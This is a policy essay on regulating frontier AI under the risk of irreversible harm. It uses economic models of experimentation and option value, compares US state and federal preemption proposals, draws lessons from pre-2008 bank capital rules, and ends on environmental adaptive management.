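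Once rules permit free models, businesses that build products on them will oppose later restrictions, as will the companies that sell those businesses chips. The Trump administration supports open-weight models partly because they give startups a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Nvidia, which sells more chips when more companies run their own models, has lobbied against "premature restrictions". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that sufficiently capable open models could help people spread infectious diseases, though his company makes its money by selling access to closed models.

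So far, American policy has been more cautious about closed models, which developers can still withdraw, than about open ones. A voluntary White House framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models but does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

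## What a trial of a rule is worth when an error may be permanent

A legislature can repeal a strict rule that turns out badly, but repealing a looser rule would not recall the models published under it. A state may still have good reason to try the looser rule, because it may do a lot of ordinary good and the chance of a permanent error may be tiny. A calculation with invented numbers shows how tiny that chance has to be for the trial to be worthwhile.

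### The arithmetic of one trial

Suppose one of the fifty states tries a new rule that has a 10% chance of being better than the existing one. If it is better, all fifty states adopt it at once, and each gains 1 unit a year for ten years, or 500 units in all. If it isn't, the trial state loses 10 units once and repeals the rule. The expected value is:

0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 10 = 50 − 9 = 41

The trial is well worth running even though it fails nine times out of ten, because failures stay small and other states copy a success. If no other state copied it, the expected value would be 0.1 × 10 − 9 = −8.

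The trial may also add a small chance, *p*, of a permanent loss of 50,000 units shared by all the states, which is as bad as every state losing 1 unit a year for a thousand years. The trial is then worth running only if 41 − 50,000*p* is above zero, so *p* must be below 0.082%, or about 1 in 1,220. At 0.5%, the expected value would be −209. Nobody could confirm from experience that *p* is low enough, since ruling out a higher value would take several thousand trials without a disaster.

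The number *p* is the chance of a permanent loss under the new rule minus the chance under the existing rule. If both rules leave a 1% chance, *p* is zero and the trial is still worth 41 units. If the new rule tightens safety, *p* may be negative. A rule that cut the chance by 0.05 percentage points would add 25 units, making the trial worth 66. Even a strict rule that had no ordinary benefits and was certain to leave the trial state 10 units worse off would be worth trying if it cut the chance by more than 0.02 percentage points.

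Irreversibility is therefore a reason against some trials and for others. Illinois's audits probably make *p* negative, because they add a duty. A strict rule can still backfire, as a reporting duty would if it led companies to monitor their models less.

A state that decides alone also counts only its own share of the permanent loss, here 1,000 units. Suppose it could attract business worth 5 units by exempting developers from security rules. The exemption would be worth it for that state if it raised the risk of the loss by less than 0.5 percentage points, but for the country only if it raised the risk by less than 0.01 points.

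### The value of waiting to learn

If a legislature can wait to decide until it knows more, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in one paper and Claude Henry in another worked this out for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses their term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher showed that this value exists even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

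Suppose a government must decide whether to let a developer publish a model's weights this year or make it wait until next year. Publication would bring benefits of 10 a year for two years, until better models replace this one. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication would bring no benefit in the second year and would do permanent harm of 60.

| Decision | This year | Next year if safe (80%) | Next year if dangerous (20%) | Expected total |
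|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

If waiting taught the government nothing, it would still face the same 20% chance next year. Publishing then would have an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so a government that waited would never publish, and publishing now would be better. If the government will learn the truth within the year, it should wait. The quasi-option value is 8, the difference in value between waiting with learning and waiting without it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book, instead measured the advantage of waiting over acting now, which here is 2. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, returned to how the two ideas are related.

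If the government has a chance *r* of learning the truth within the year, waiting is worth 8*r*, so it beats publishing now only if *r* is above 75%. A government that delays publication without testing the model loses the benefits and gets little in return.

A government that expects to learn more should sometimes be less careful now, as the economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980. Suppose a dangerous model may already be in circulation, again with a chance of 20% and a harm of 60. The government can protect hospitals and power grids now for 10, or in a hurry next year for 25. If it will learn nothing by then, it should spend the 10 now, because the expected harm without protection is 12. If it will learn the truth by then, it should wait and spend the 25 only if protection is needed, at an expected cost of 5.

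The two precautions differ in how their value changes with the government's beliefs. If *q* is next year's estimate of the chance of danger, having kept the weights private is worth the larger of 0 and 70*q* − 10, and having built the defences is worth the smaller of 60*q* and 25. Without news, *q* stays at 20%, and with news it moves to either 0 or 100%. News raises the average value of having kept the weights private from 4 to 12, because that value stays at zero for low *q* and then climbs. It lowers the average value of the early defences from 12 to 5, because their value climbs first and then levels off. Epstein showed more generally that the prospect of better information justifies more of a precaution whose value curves upward, as with private weights, and less of one whose value flattens out, as with early defences.

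Expecting better evidence about AI is a good reason to hold back a model's weights. It can also be a reason to postpone an expensive licensing agency, provided the government could still set one up in time, because money spent on a precaution may be impossible to recover too. The OECD makes this point about policy costs in general.

### When nobody can put a limit on the loss

The figure of 50,000 was invented, and nobody knows how large a permanent loss could be. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that the worst possibilities of climate change could dominate the calculation. Suppose a loss of 50,000 has a 0.01% chance, and each loss ten times as large is ten times less likely. Each size then adds 5 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as larger losses are included. If each loss ten times as large were instead a hundred times less likely, the sizes would add 5,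 0.5, 0.05 and so on, and the total would stay below 5.6.

A risk has a "fat tail" when the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme. Weitzman thought that climate risk had one because scientists have so little experience of extreme warming. He also assumed that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer, without limit. Together, these assumptions implied no limit on what society should pay to reduce the risk. He did not take this implication literally, but concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis could depend heavily on how the analyst treats the worst cases.

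William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinite answer holds only under special assumptions about how much people dread extreme losses. People accept small chances of death whenever they drive, so they don't treat even death as infinitely bad. Pindyck added that if the loss has any limit, a fat tail doesn't always justify more spending than a thin one. He and Ian Martin later showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't judge each separately, because paying to avoid one leaves less money for the others.

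The critics are right about the infinite answer, which would be useless for AI rules anyway. If any increase in the chance of catastrophe were unacceptable, a legislature could never change a rule, because somebody could always describe how the change might make things worse. But Weitzman's point about worst cases still matters. If the permanent loss in the fifty-state example were 500,000 instead of 50,000, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 0.082% to 0.0082%. A legislature that reasons this way should state the loss it has assumed and check whether a different figure would change its decision.

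### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists who have modeled this problem for AI disagree about whether to speed up or slow down, mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If this happens, some sectors can't switch back, as schools might not be able to give up language models even after finding that they harm learning. Society learns about the danger as time passes, however many sectors have switched, so each quiet year makes people more optimistic. Before any disaster, a sector should switch when:

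yearly gain from switching > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (lifetime loss if the sector is stuck)

Here *μ* is the current estimated probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is dangerous, and *η* is the chance that a sector can't switch back. In their example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* would fall to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

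Sectors should therefore switch gradually, beginning with those where a disaster would do least damage. In the example, this takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. In the most dangerous sector, being stuck would cost about 340 times the sector's initial yearly output at 2.6% growth and about 2,050 times at 3.8%. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the gains, the better technology should spread faster.

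The 40 and 60 years are only illustrations. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values, and they got the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk to allow for lesser harms. Their model also has businesses adopting AI gradually, so a slower rollout would not help if a single published model were enough to cause the harm. A more robust conclusion is that firms will adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since AI-made disinformation could be bad for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Their solution is a tax on use that differs by sector or, if that's impractical, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

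Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about harms by using AI. A planner chooses how widely people use it in each of two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. If AI is harmful, the chance that anybody notices during the first period equals the level of use, so full use would reveal whether AI is harmful and no use would reveal nothing.

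The next table gives the best level of use in the first period, according to his payoff formulas, when *b* is 1, *d* is 4 and the planner discounts the second period by 10%. The last column uses Gans's version of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls "lab learning", with an 80% chance that a laboratory detects the harm without anybody using AI.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
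|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% | None |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% | None |
| 35% | None | Full | None | None |

If adoption is reversible, a planner who thinks there is a 35% chance of harm should still adopt AI fully. The expected loss in the first period is 0.4, but the planner will then know whether to continue, which is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. If adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes an optimistic planner more careful and can make a mildly pessimistic one more willing to adopt. With lab learning, the planner can learn about AI without using it, so waiting is better.

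Each assumption suits some harms better than others. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which may discourage students at first but later help them learn. That change would be hard to observe in a laboratory. Laboratory tests work much better for dangerous abilities such as hacking, because evaluators can look for them before anyone outside the company has the model. But the attack on Hugging Face in July came out of such a test, so laboratory testing also carries risk.

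Gans writes mainly about harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, and his argument is much weaker for permanent catastrophes. When adoption is reversible, his payoffs imply that the planner should accept any chance of harm below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* is the harm and *δ* is the weight on the second period. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake.) Without learning, the limit would be *b*/*d*. Because *δ* is less than 1, learning from use less than doubles the acceptable chance, so if the harm is thousands of times larger than the benefit, that chance stays tiny.

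Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They consider a firm that knows at least as much as the regulator and gains more than society does from success, or suffers less from failure. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. If even such a risk-loving firm stays below the cap, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and its restraint helps everyone. They prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or wants. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

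This result is attractive because a regulator rarely knows what a developer knows. But it assumes the firm must obey the regulator's cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also call a 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. They wrote in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Even without that attack, a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for their judgment.

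### Why each state waits for another

In the fifty-state example, the trial is worth 41 to the country but −8 to the state that runs it. The other 49 states would expect to gain a total of 49 without taking any risk. A legislature that cared only about its own residents would therefore let another state go first, and if every legislature did so, no state would run the trial.

A state can copy another state's rule with almost no effort. Ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors, according to *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002). In an earlier model, from *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980), politicians benefited from doing better than their neighbours but could not react to what those neighbours did. Strumpf added that reaction and found that a central government will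 usually experiment more than separate states if the states are similar or numerous, because each state then has more to gain by waiting for others to experiment. Separate states may do better when there are several new policies to test, since a central government is likely to try only one at a time. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) also concludes that decentralisation usually leads to too little experimentation.

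Callander and Harstad's *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013, published in a journal in 2015) shows a subtler problem: districts may experiment too little when they can copy each other's successes. Suppose an experiment costs 0.3 and has a 50% chance of producing a policy worth 1. A district on its own would run it, since the expected gain is 0.5. If an identical neighbour is already running its own experiment, the district gains from a second one only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 25%, so the expected gain of 0.25 is less than the cost, even though the two districts together would be better off if both experimented.

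Each district can discourage its neighbour from free riding by choosing a policy that the neighbour would not want to copy. Callander and Harstad show that districts with moderately different preferences will do this even at some loss to themselves. Their experiments are therefore less useful to others, and both districts would do best if their policies were more alike. Frontier AI rules do not seem to have diverged in this way, since New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions.

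A central authority can do three things about this. The simplest is to pay a state to run the trial. In the fifty-state example, a grant of slightly more than 8 would make the trial worthwhile for that state, and the other states would still be much better off. For a disclosure law, the grant could cover the cost of analysing incident reports and publishing them in a form that other states can use.

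A central government can promise to choose one policy for everyone later. In Callander and Harstad's model, this turns experimentation into a tournament, because each district wants its own policy to become the national one. Districts then have more reason to experiment, especially when experiments usually fail, and more reason to choose policies that others could accept. Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that this guidance from the centre was "not usurping the power of the states". Congress could apply the idea by letting states run their AI laws until a fixed date and then basing a national law on the most successful. Overriding the laws before they produced results would prevent this competition.

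Strict rules have local costs while their benefits spread to other states, so states will free ride and try too few of them. States may also try too many lax rules, because a lax rule can bring business to one state while everyone shares the danger. A tournament would not correct this imbalance, because politicians could win it with a popular rule that happened to be dangerous. A central authority therefore also needs to set a common minimum standard that forbids any trial that would raise the chance of a permanent loss by more than the country can accept.

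### When caution is permanent too

The usual objection to this reasoning is that caution can also do permanent harm. People may die of diseases that a delayed model would have helped cure, a country may permanently lose a technological lead, and a temporary rule may last for decades. In the publication example, waiting was better than publishing by 2, so if a year's delay also caused permanent harm of 3, the government should publish now.

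Deaths caused by a delay are irreversible too, and should be included even though they are harder to count. But the harm from a delay depends mostly on how long it lasts. If holding back a technology does 1 unit of harm a year in each of the fifty states, a one-year delay does 50 units of harm, and is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the 50,000-unit loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut the chance by more than 1 percentage point. This favours short delays in which somebody does the tests the delay is meant to allow. It also favours rules that apply only to the most dangerous models, since most medical benefits may not depend on publishing those models' weights.

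The lost lead is a more serious problem because it can change the sign of *p*. Suppose a strict rule reduces the risk from a country's own developers by 0.1 percentage points but lets a less careful rival get ahead, which adds 0.15 points. The rule then increases the total risk, for an expected loss of 25 units. The time a rule takes therefore matters. Recent estimates put the lead of the top closed-model developers over open-weight models at four to seven months, so a year-long pause could use up all of it. Publishing a safety framework or admitting an auditor takes far less time, so the objection is weak against most of the rules that American states have passed.

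An expiry date can keep a rule from outlasting its purpose, but the rule may then lapse just as models become more dangerous. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the ideal tax eventually falls to zero only if *λ*, which governs how fast society learns about the danger, is higher than the technology's growth rate. This suggests that if models improve faster than evaluators learn about them, a few years without incident are a poor reason to let a rule lapse. A mandatory review on a fixed date, which EU law already requires for the AI Act, is safer than automatic expiry, though it depends on legislators acting on what they find.

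In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock suggest avoiding most of these costs by preparing to regulate instead of regulating now. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, government testing of models before release, stronger security for model weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. In the publication example, these measures raise *r*, the chance that the government learns the truth in time, and waiting is worthwhile only if *r* is high.

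Winter and Bullock's proposal assumes that the benefits of AI will probably outweigh its risks and that governments will act once the evidence is clear. The second assumption is more doubtful. Britain's AI Security Institute already has much of the technical capacity they want, but no British official could use its findings to delay a release. A government facing an irreversible decision needs the legal power to delay it as well as the ability to learn.

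## Several rulebooks as protection against one mistaken rule

States would have a reason to let their rules differ even if they never learned anything from one another. Nobody knows which rules suit frontier AI, so any rule a legislature picks may turn out to be wrong. If every jurisdiction has adopted that rule, they all make the same mistake at once. Different rules would probably let some of them avoid it.

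This protection depends on how much the rules differ and on whether the damage from a bad rule stays in the jurisdiction that adopted it. Bank regulation is a useful test, because governments spent the twenty years before the 2008 financial crisis making their rules more alike.

### The bank rules before 2008

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners have put in, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of central bankers and supervisors, agreed on how much capital banks should hold. The requirement was 8% of a bank's assets, but riskier assets counted for more and safer ones for less. By the mid-2000s, an investment of $1,000 needed these amounts:

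| What the bank holds | Capital required |
|---|---|
| A loan to a company | $80 |
| A home mortgage | $40 |
| A highly rated security backed by many mortgages | $16 |
| US government debt | $0 |

A bank with $40 of capital could hold either $1,000 of mortgages or $2,500 of securities made from mortgages. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that this difference drew banks around the world into the same investment. Treating mortgages as fairly safe had been reasonable in the 1980s, when lenders gave them to people with good credit. Two decades later, lenders were also offering "subprime" mortgages to people who could keep up with payments only if house prices rose. Securities made from these loans got the same high ratings, so banks could hold them with the same small amount of capital.

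When American house prices fell, the losses spread abroad because foreign banks had made the same bet. In one large market for short-term borrowing against bundled loans, foreign banks had raised $412 billion of the $714 billion that commercial banks borrowed in dollars. Romano also notes that banks held more mortgage securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds did. She infers that investors without Basel's incentives did not find these securities attractive.

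The inference is plausible but doesn't show that the rules caused the crisis. Some of the American firms that failed, such as Lehman Brothers, were not commercial banks. Romano accepts that banks might have copied one another anyway, since investors rarely blame a manager whose bank fails along with all the others. She makes the narrower claim that the common rules gave banks an obvious strategy to converge on, and that this turned an American problem into a global one. The rules were also slow to change, because many countries had to agree to any revision.

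Romano recommends allowing some diversity in national rules and updating the common ones regularly. Goodhart and Wagner (2012) worried about similarity among the banks themselves. In *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, they complained that the reforms after the crisis ignored this problem.

AI regulators could make a similar mistake by requiring every developer to pass the same safety test. Developers would train their models to pass it and would all miss whatever the test missed. Romano cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

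### Shopping for a lenient regulator

The usual argument for common rules is that differing rules invite regulatory arbitrage, in which businesses arrange their affairs to fall under the most lenient ones. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied money that banks in 26 countries sent to 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. More money flowed from countries with strict bank rules to countries with lenient ones. Banks based in strict countries were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in lenient ones.

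The effect was much stronger when the lenient country was rich and protected property and lenders well. Houston and colleagues conclude that weak rules alone don't attract much money, which makes a race to the bottom less likely. Weak rules alone probably won't attract frontier AI developers either, because they need reliable power, specialised chips and skilled staff.

Common rules don't prevent arbitrage either, because companies also look for lenient categories within a single rulebook. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that commercial banks had moved $1.3 trillion of assets into separate entities before the financial crisis while still guaranteeing them. The banks kept the risk but designed the guarantees partly to reduce the capital they had to hold. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping a model's training just below a legal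 threshold.

Differences between rulebooks can also push standards up. *What happened to the dream of consistent regulation?*, an editorial in the financial trade publication GlobalCapital, describes how the United States, Britain and Switzerland set tougher bank rules than the international ones after the banking crisis, in what it calls a race to the top. But those governments had just paid for a banking collapse, and governments that have not yet suffered an AI disaster may feel less need to be strict.

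### How much protection different rules give

Statistics can show how much a mixture of rules reduces the uncertainty. Suppose *n* jurisdictions each adopt a rule, and each rule's result has a variance of *s*², a measure of how far it could fall from what legislators expect. Let *r* be the correlation between any two rules, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always go wrong together. The variance of the average result is then:

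*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

The formula comes from adding the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariance terms between different rules, each equal to *rs*², and dividing the sum by *n*². The next table gives the share of a single rule's variance that remains.

| Correlation | 2 rules | 5 rules | 50 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84% | 80% |
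| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two rules with a correlation of 0.2 give more protection than fifty with a correlation of 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI laws, but those of California, New York and Illinois must be highly correlated where it matters most, because their legislators chose the same threshold and definition of an incident. If all fifty states adopted that text, the country would have hardly any more protection against a mistake in it. The European Union's Code of Practice is a better hedge because it covers the stolen-weights case, which none of the three state laws covers.

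The formula describes the average result, which is the right measure when losses add up, as when a bad rule damages one country's banks and leaves others alone. It is misleading when a single failure harms everyone. Suppose five jurisdictions each host one developer, and any rule has a 10% chance of being so wrong that a global catastrophe follows. If all five share a rule, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If they have five different rules whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the shared rule is safer because one failure is as bad as five.

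The result reverses if the same developers operate in all five jurisdictions and must follow all five rules. A danger then gets through only if every rule misses it. If the rules' errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, whereas five identical rules would still miss it 10% of the time. US state laws are closer to this case because the large developers sell in every state, so differences between strict state rules can add protection. The United States and China are closer to the earlier case, since each hosts developers that the other can't fully control.

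Mistakes that make rules too strict also accumulate. If each of the five rules had an independent 10% chance of being needlessly burdensome, a developer that had to obey all of them would have a 41% chance of facing at least one such burden. This gives companies a good reason to want a single rulebook, even if every state writes its law carefully.

### The American dispute over one rulebook

Congress can displace state laws, and the technology industry has been asking it to do so since 2025. A budget bill that year included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety law to replace them. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025.

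President Trump then tried executive action, issuing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force against state AI laws, which the department did in January 2026. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, but a National Law Review article in May 2026 described that work as stalled and the state laws as still in force.

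Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act while under this pressure, before anyone had to comply, so it learned nothing about whether the law worked. The act imposed duties on companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending, and legislators later postponed it until the end of June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Polis had voiced doubts about the original when he signed it.

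In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the new federal standards.

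The narrower FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also give the federal government a power that no state has. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), federal orders could restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order.

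On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It does not override any state law, and courts cannot enforce it.

Trahan changed her position on 19 November, releasing an outline that would turn the bill's ceiling into a floor so that more protective state laws would survive. She has not published the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

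The November elections improved its chances. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they take control in January. Their Senate majority is still short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Bills that have not passed by January expire, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. At the panel in Washington on 1 December, neither Doug Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within a year. The states may act sooner, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

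### What each side argues

The industry's main argument is cost. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

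The estimate also covers all state AI laws, of which legislators passed 131 in 2025 alone by the association's count. Very few of them concern frontier developers. At the December panel, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, gave a fair example of conflicting rules, citing laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He also argued that such conflicts hurt small businesses most. Frontier laws don't apply to small businesses, and the three that states have enacted rarely conflict because their wording is similar.

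Critics of state regulation also object that a state can impose its experiment on outsiders. The Cato Institute makes this complaint about California, and the objection follows from Brandeis's condition. A Texan who gets a model late because of a California law has no vote in California, though states without rules impose risks on outsiders too. The objection would have been serious for SB 1047, because a ban on releasing a model in California could have delayed it everywhere. It matters much less for a law that only requires developers to publish documents.

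EPIC argues that only Congress, not the president or a federal agency acting alone, can override state laws. It repeated this argument in July, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflicted. Butler would accept a strong federal law, with courts settling any direct conflicts between it and state laws.

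State legislators mostly worry about losing the ability to respond. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that the industry would use the freeze in court against other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported. This fits the record so far, since the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the state definitions six months after SB 53 took effect.

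Someone can support a federal law without supporting a ceiling on state rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its broad preemption.

### Comparing a floor with a ceiling

The distinction made earlier between strict and lax mistakes helps in choosing between the two. The table assumes that the federal law places duties directly on developers.

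| Possible mistake | With a ceiling | With a floor |
|---|---|---|
| The federal rule is too weak | States can't tighten it | Any state can tighten it |
| The federal rule is too strict | Everyone is stuck with it until Congress acts | Everyone is stuck with it until Congress acts |
| A state adds a useless strict rule | Can't happen | Developers bear the cost until the state repeals it |

If the federal rule is too strict, making it a ceiling instead of a floor doesn't help, because states can't excuse developers from a federal duty either way. The choice matters only when the federal rule is too weak or a state adds a bad rule of its own. A state can repeal its bad rule, but a weak federal rule could allow a failure that nobody can undo. A floor is therefore the better choice for weight security, dangerous abilities and loss of control, because it lets states try stricter rules but not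 laxer ones.

Useless state rules can still cause losses under a floor. In the fifty-state example with a permanent loss of 50,000 units, a useless state rule that makes every state lose 1 unit a year for five years loses the country 250 units. A good state rule would have to cut the chance of the permanent loss by half a percentage point to offset that. If nine out of ten added rules were useless, the tenth would have to cut that chance by 4.5 points to make up for them. Reporting rules cost much less, so they need to achieve much less. But a floor does not make every strict state law worth having, and Congress could reasonably keep some decisions, such as banning a release, for the federal government.

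A ceiling with a working federal power to stop dangerous models might also be safer than a floor without that power. The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered roughly that exchange. But it relied on federal officials to notice the danger while preventing states from demanding the better reports and audits that would alert those officials. Trahan's outline could remove this conflict if the final bill also keeps the power to stop a model.

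"More protective" is also hard to define. Suppose the federal law required a private audit every year, and a state wanted government scientists to test each model instead. The state's rule might be better, but a developer could argue that it was different rather than more protective, and therefore void. Lawsuits could take years. Congress could reduce these disputes by letting states add duties without replacing federal ones, or by naming an agency to settle them quickly.

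### When the floor itself is wrong

The Basel rules also set only a minimum. Any country could require its banks to hold more capital, but few regulators did, and the freedom didn't help much. American regulators did limit total borrowing with a separate leverage ratio, and European banks, many of which had no such limit, entered the crisis with more debt. But American regulators did not raise the capital requirement for subprime mortgages. Both parties wanted more people on low incomes to own homes, and officials thought the subprime market was too small to endanger the economy.

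A mistaken federal AI floor could fail in the same way. If it used a threshold of training compute to measure danger, companies would organise their compliance around that threshold, auditors would check it, and many state legislators would assume that Congress had dealt with the problem. Dangerous models below the threshold would get little attention anywhere. A floor can also waste effort by making every developer run a test that no longer reveals anything, and no state could drop the test to find out whether dropping it did any harm.

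Romano's comparison of bank rules suggests how to limit the damage from a mistaken rule. A simple leverage ratio doesn't favour any particular asset, so it wouldn't have pushed banks towards mortgages. A minimum standard for AI could likewise set a few plain duties without prescribing how to test. An agency would still have to update the standard, because Congress may take years to correct a definition.

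A national regulator can also vary a rule on purpose. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission ran a randomised trial that lifted a restriction on short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The commission didn't find the bad effects that company managers had predicted, and it changed the rule. There are too few frontier developers for a trial like that, but a regulator could assign them different reporting forms or audit methods and compare what it learns.

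Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014) proposes letting a country depart from the Basel rules after a review by other countries. Those countries would then monitor the results and withdraw permission if the departure increased the risk to the whole financial system. Congress could give states a similar way to ask for exceptions to a federal minimum standard for AI. This would suit a state that wanted to replace one kind of audit with another, since officials could compare the findings and reverse the change, but not a state that wanted to try weaker security for model weights.

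## What environmental adaptive management shows about thresholds

Long before anyone regulated AI, environmental agencies were testing rules on systems that might not recover from a bad one. A fisheries manager has to set a catch limit every year without knowing how many fish there are, and a limit that is too high for too long can destroy the stock. Since the 1970s ecologists have urged agencies to use adaptive management, which means running such policies as planned experiments, monitoring the results and revising the policies accordingly. Agencies have praised the idea far more often than they have practised it, and some got the evidence in time but did not act on it.

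### Rival models and planned experiments

The idea dates from *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, a 1978 book by the ecologist C.S. Holling and his colleagues. They objected that agencies predicted a project's effects once, before approving it, although ecosystems keep changing. The fisheries scientist Carl Walters took the argument further in *Adaptive management of renewable resources* (1986), calling for "deliberately experimental policies", which managers choose partly to learn from the results.

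In a full version of adaptive management, managers agree on goals with the people affected and write down at least two options. They state how they think the system works, preferably as rival models that make different predictions. Then they act, monitor what happens and adjust.

American duck hunting shows how the steps fit together. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has set hunting seasons using several models of the mallard population. One question that divides the models is whether hunting adds to the number of ducks that die each year, or mostly kills ducks that would have died anyway. Suppose the agency gives each answer a 50% chance. The first model predicts 7 million ducks next spring and the second predicts 8 million. The spring survey, which typically misses the true figure by about half a million, finds 7.8 million. That result is 0.92 as likely as a perfect match if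 the second model is right, but only 0.28 as likely if the first is. The first model's new probability is:

(0.5 × 0.28) ÷ (0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.92) ≈ 23%

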